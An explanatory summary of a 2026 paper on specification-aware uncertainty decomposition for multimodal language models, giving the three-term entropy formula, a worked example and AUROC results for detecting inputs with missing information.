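For a language model, ambiguity often comes from the question. "Who won the race?" may have a definite answer once the user specifies the race. Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, separate this kind of uncertainty from disagreement between models. They generate several possible clarifications z of an input and give each one to several models θ. The total entropy then splits into three parts:

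H(q) = E[H(q_z,θ)] + E[KL(q_z,θ ‖ q_θ)] + E[KL(q_θ ‖ q)]

Here q_z,θ is one model's prediction for one clarification, q_θ is that model's average prediction over clarifications, and q is the average over both clarifications and models. The first term is the uncertainty that remains after clarification. The middle term, called specification uncertainty, measures how much the answer depends on the clarification. The last term is the mutual information between the answer and the choice of model.

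If "the race" is equally likely to mean either of two races, and every model knows both winners, the total entropy is ln 2, and all of it is specification uncertainty. The ordinary two-part formula assigns it to data uncertainty, so the result doesn't show that a follow-up question would remove it.

Vashurin and colleagues tested whether each term could identify inputs with missing information. They used four different multimodal models and computed entropy over the meanings of the answers, so that paraphrases counted as the same answer. The text tests compared passages with and without a key phrase, and questions with one or several interpretations. The image tests compared photographs with 30% and 10% masked, and the audio test used spoken versions of the passages. The AUROCs were:

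| Test | Specification uncertainty | Disagreement between models | Ordinary data uncertainty, without clarifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages with a phrase removed | 78.7% | 52.3% | 77.1% |
| Questions with several interpretations | 60.2% | 44.0% | 50.7% |
| Masked photographs, VQS | 66.1% | 50.7% | 53.6% |
| Masked photographs, ImageNet | 69.0% | 49.1% | 57.7% |
| Spoken passages with a phrase removed | 77.4% | 49.4% | 72.3% |

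Specification uncertainty was the best of the three scores on every test, though on written passages it barely beat ordinary data uncertainty. Its advantage was larger for questions with several interpretations, and larger still with ensembles of fine-tuned Gemma models, where specification uncertainty reached 66–67% while ordinary data uncertainty stayed near 50%.

Disagreement mostly performed close to chance on these tests, as expected if it measures ignorance rather than ambiguity. However, it identified wrong answers about the masked photographs with AUROCs of 73–78%. These results support separating ambiguity from disagreement in multimodal language models, but finding incomplete questions is a different task from finding outliers.

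The method also depends on good clarifications. In the text tests, another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, wrote five for each input. If these missed the intended meaning, the estimate of specification uncertainty could be too low. Vashurin and colleagues note that ordinary pairs of inputs and labels aren't enough to determine how much uncertainty a clarification would remove. For a handwritten digit, someone would need extra information, such as the rest of the phone number, to know whether context would show if it was a 4 or a 9.
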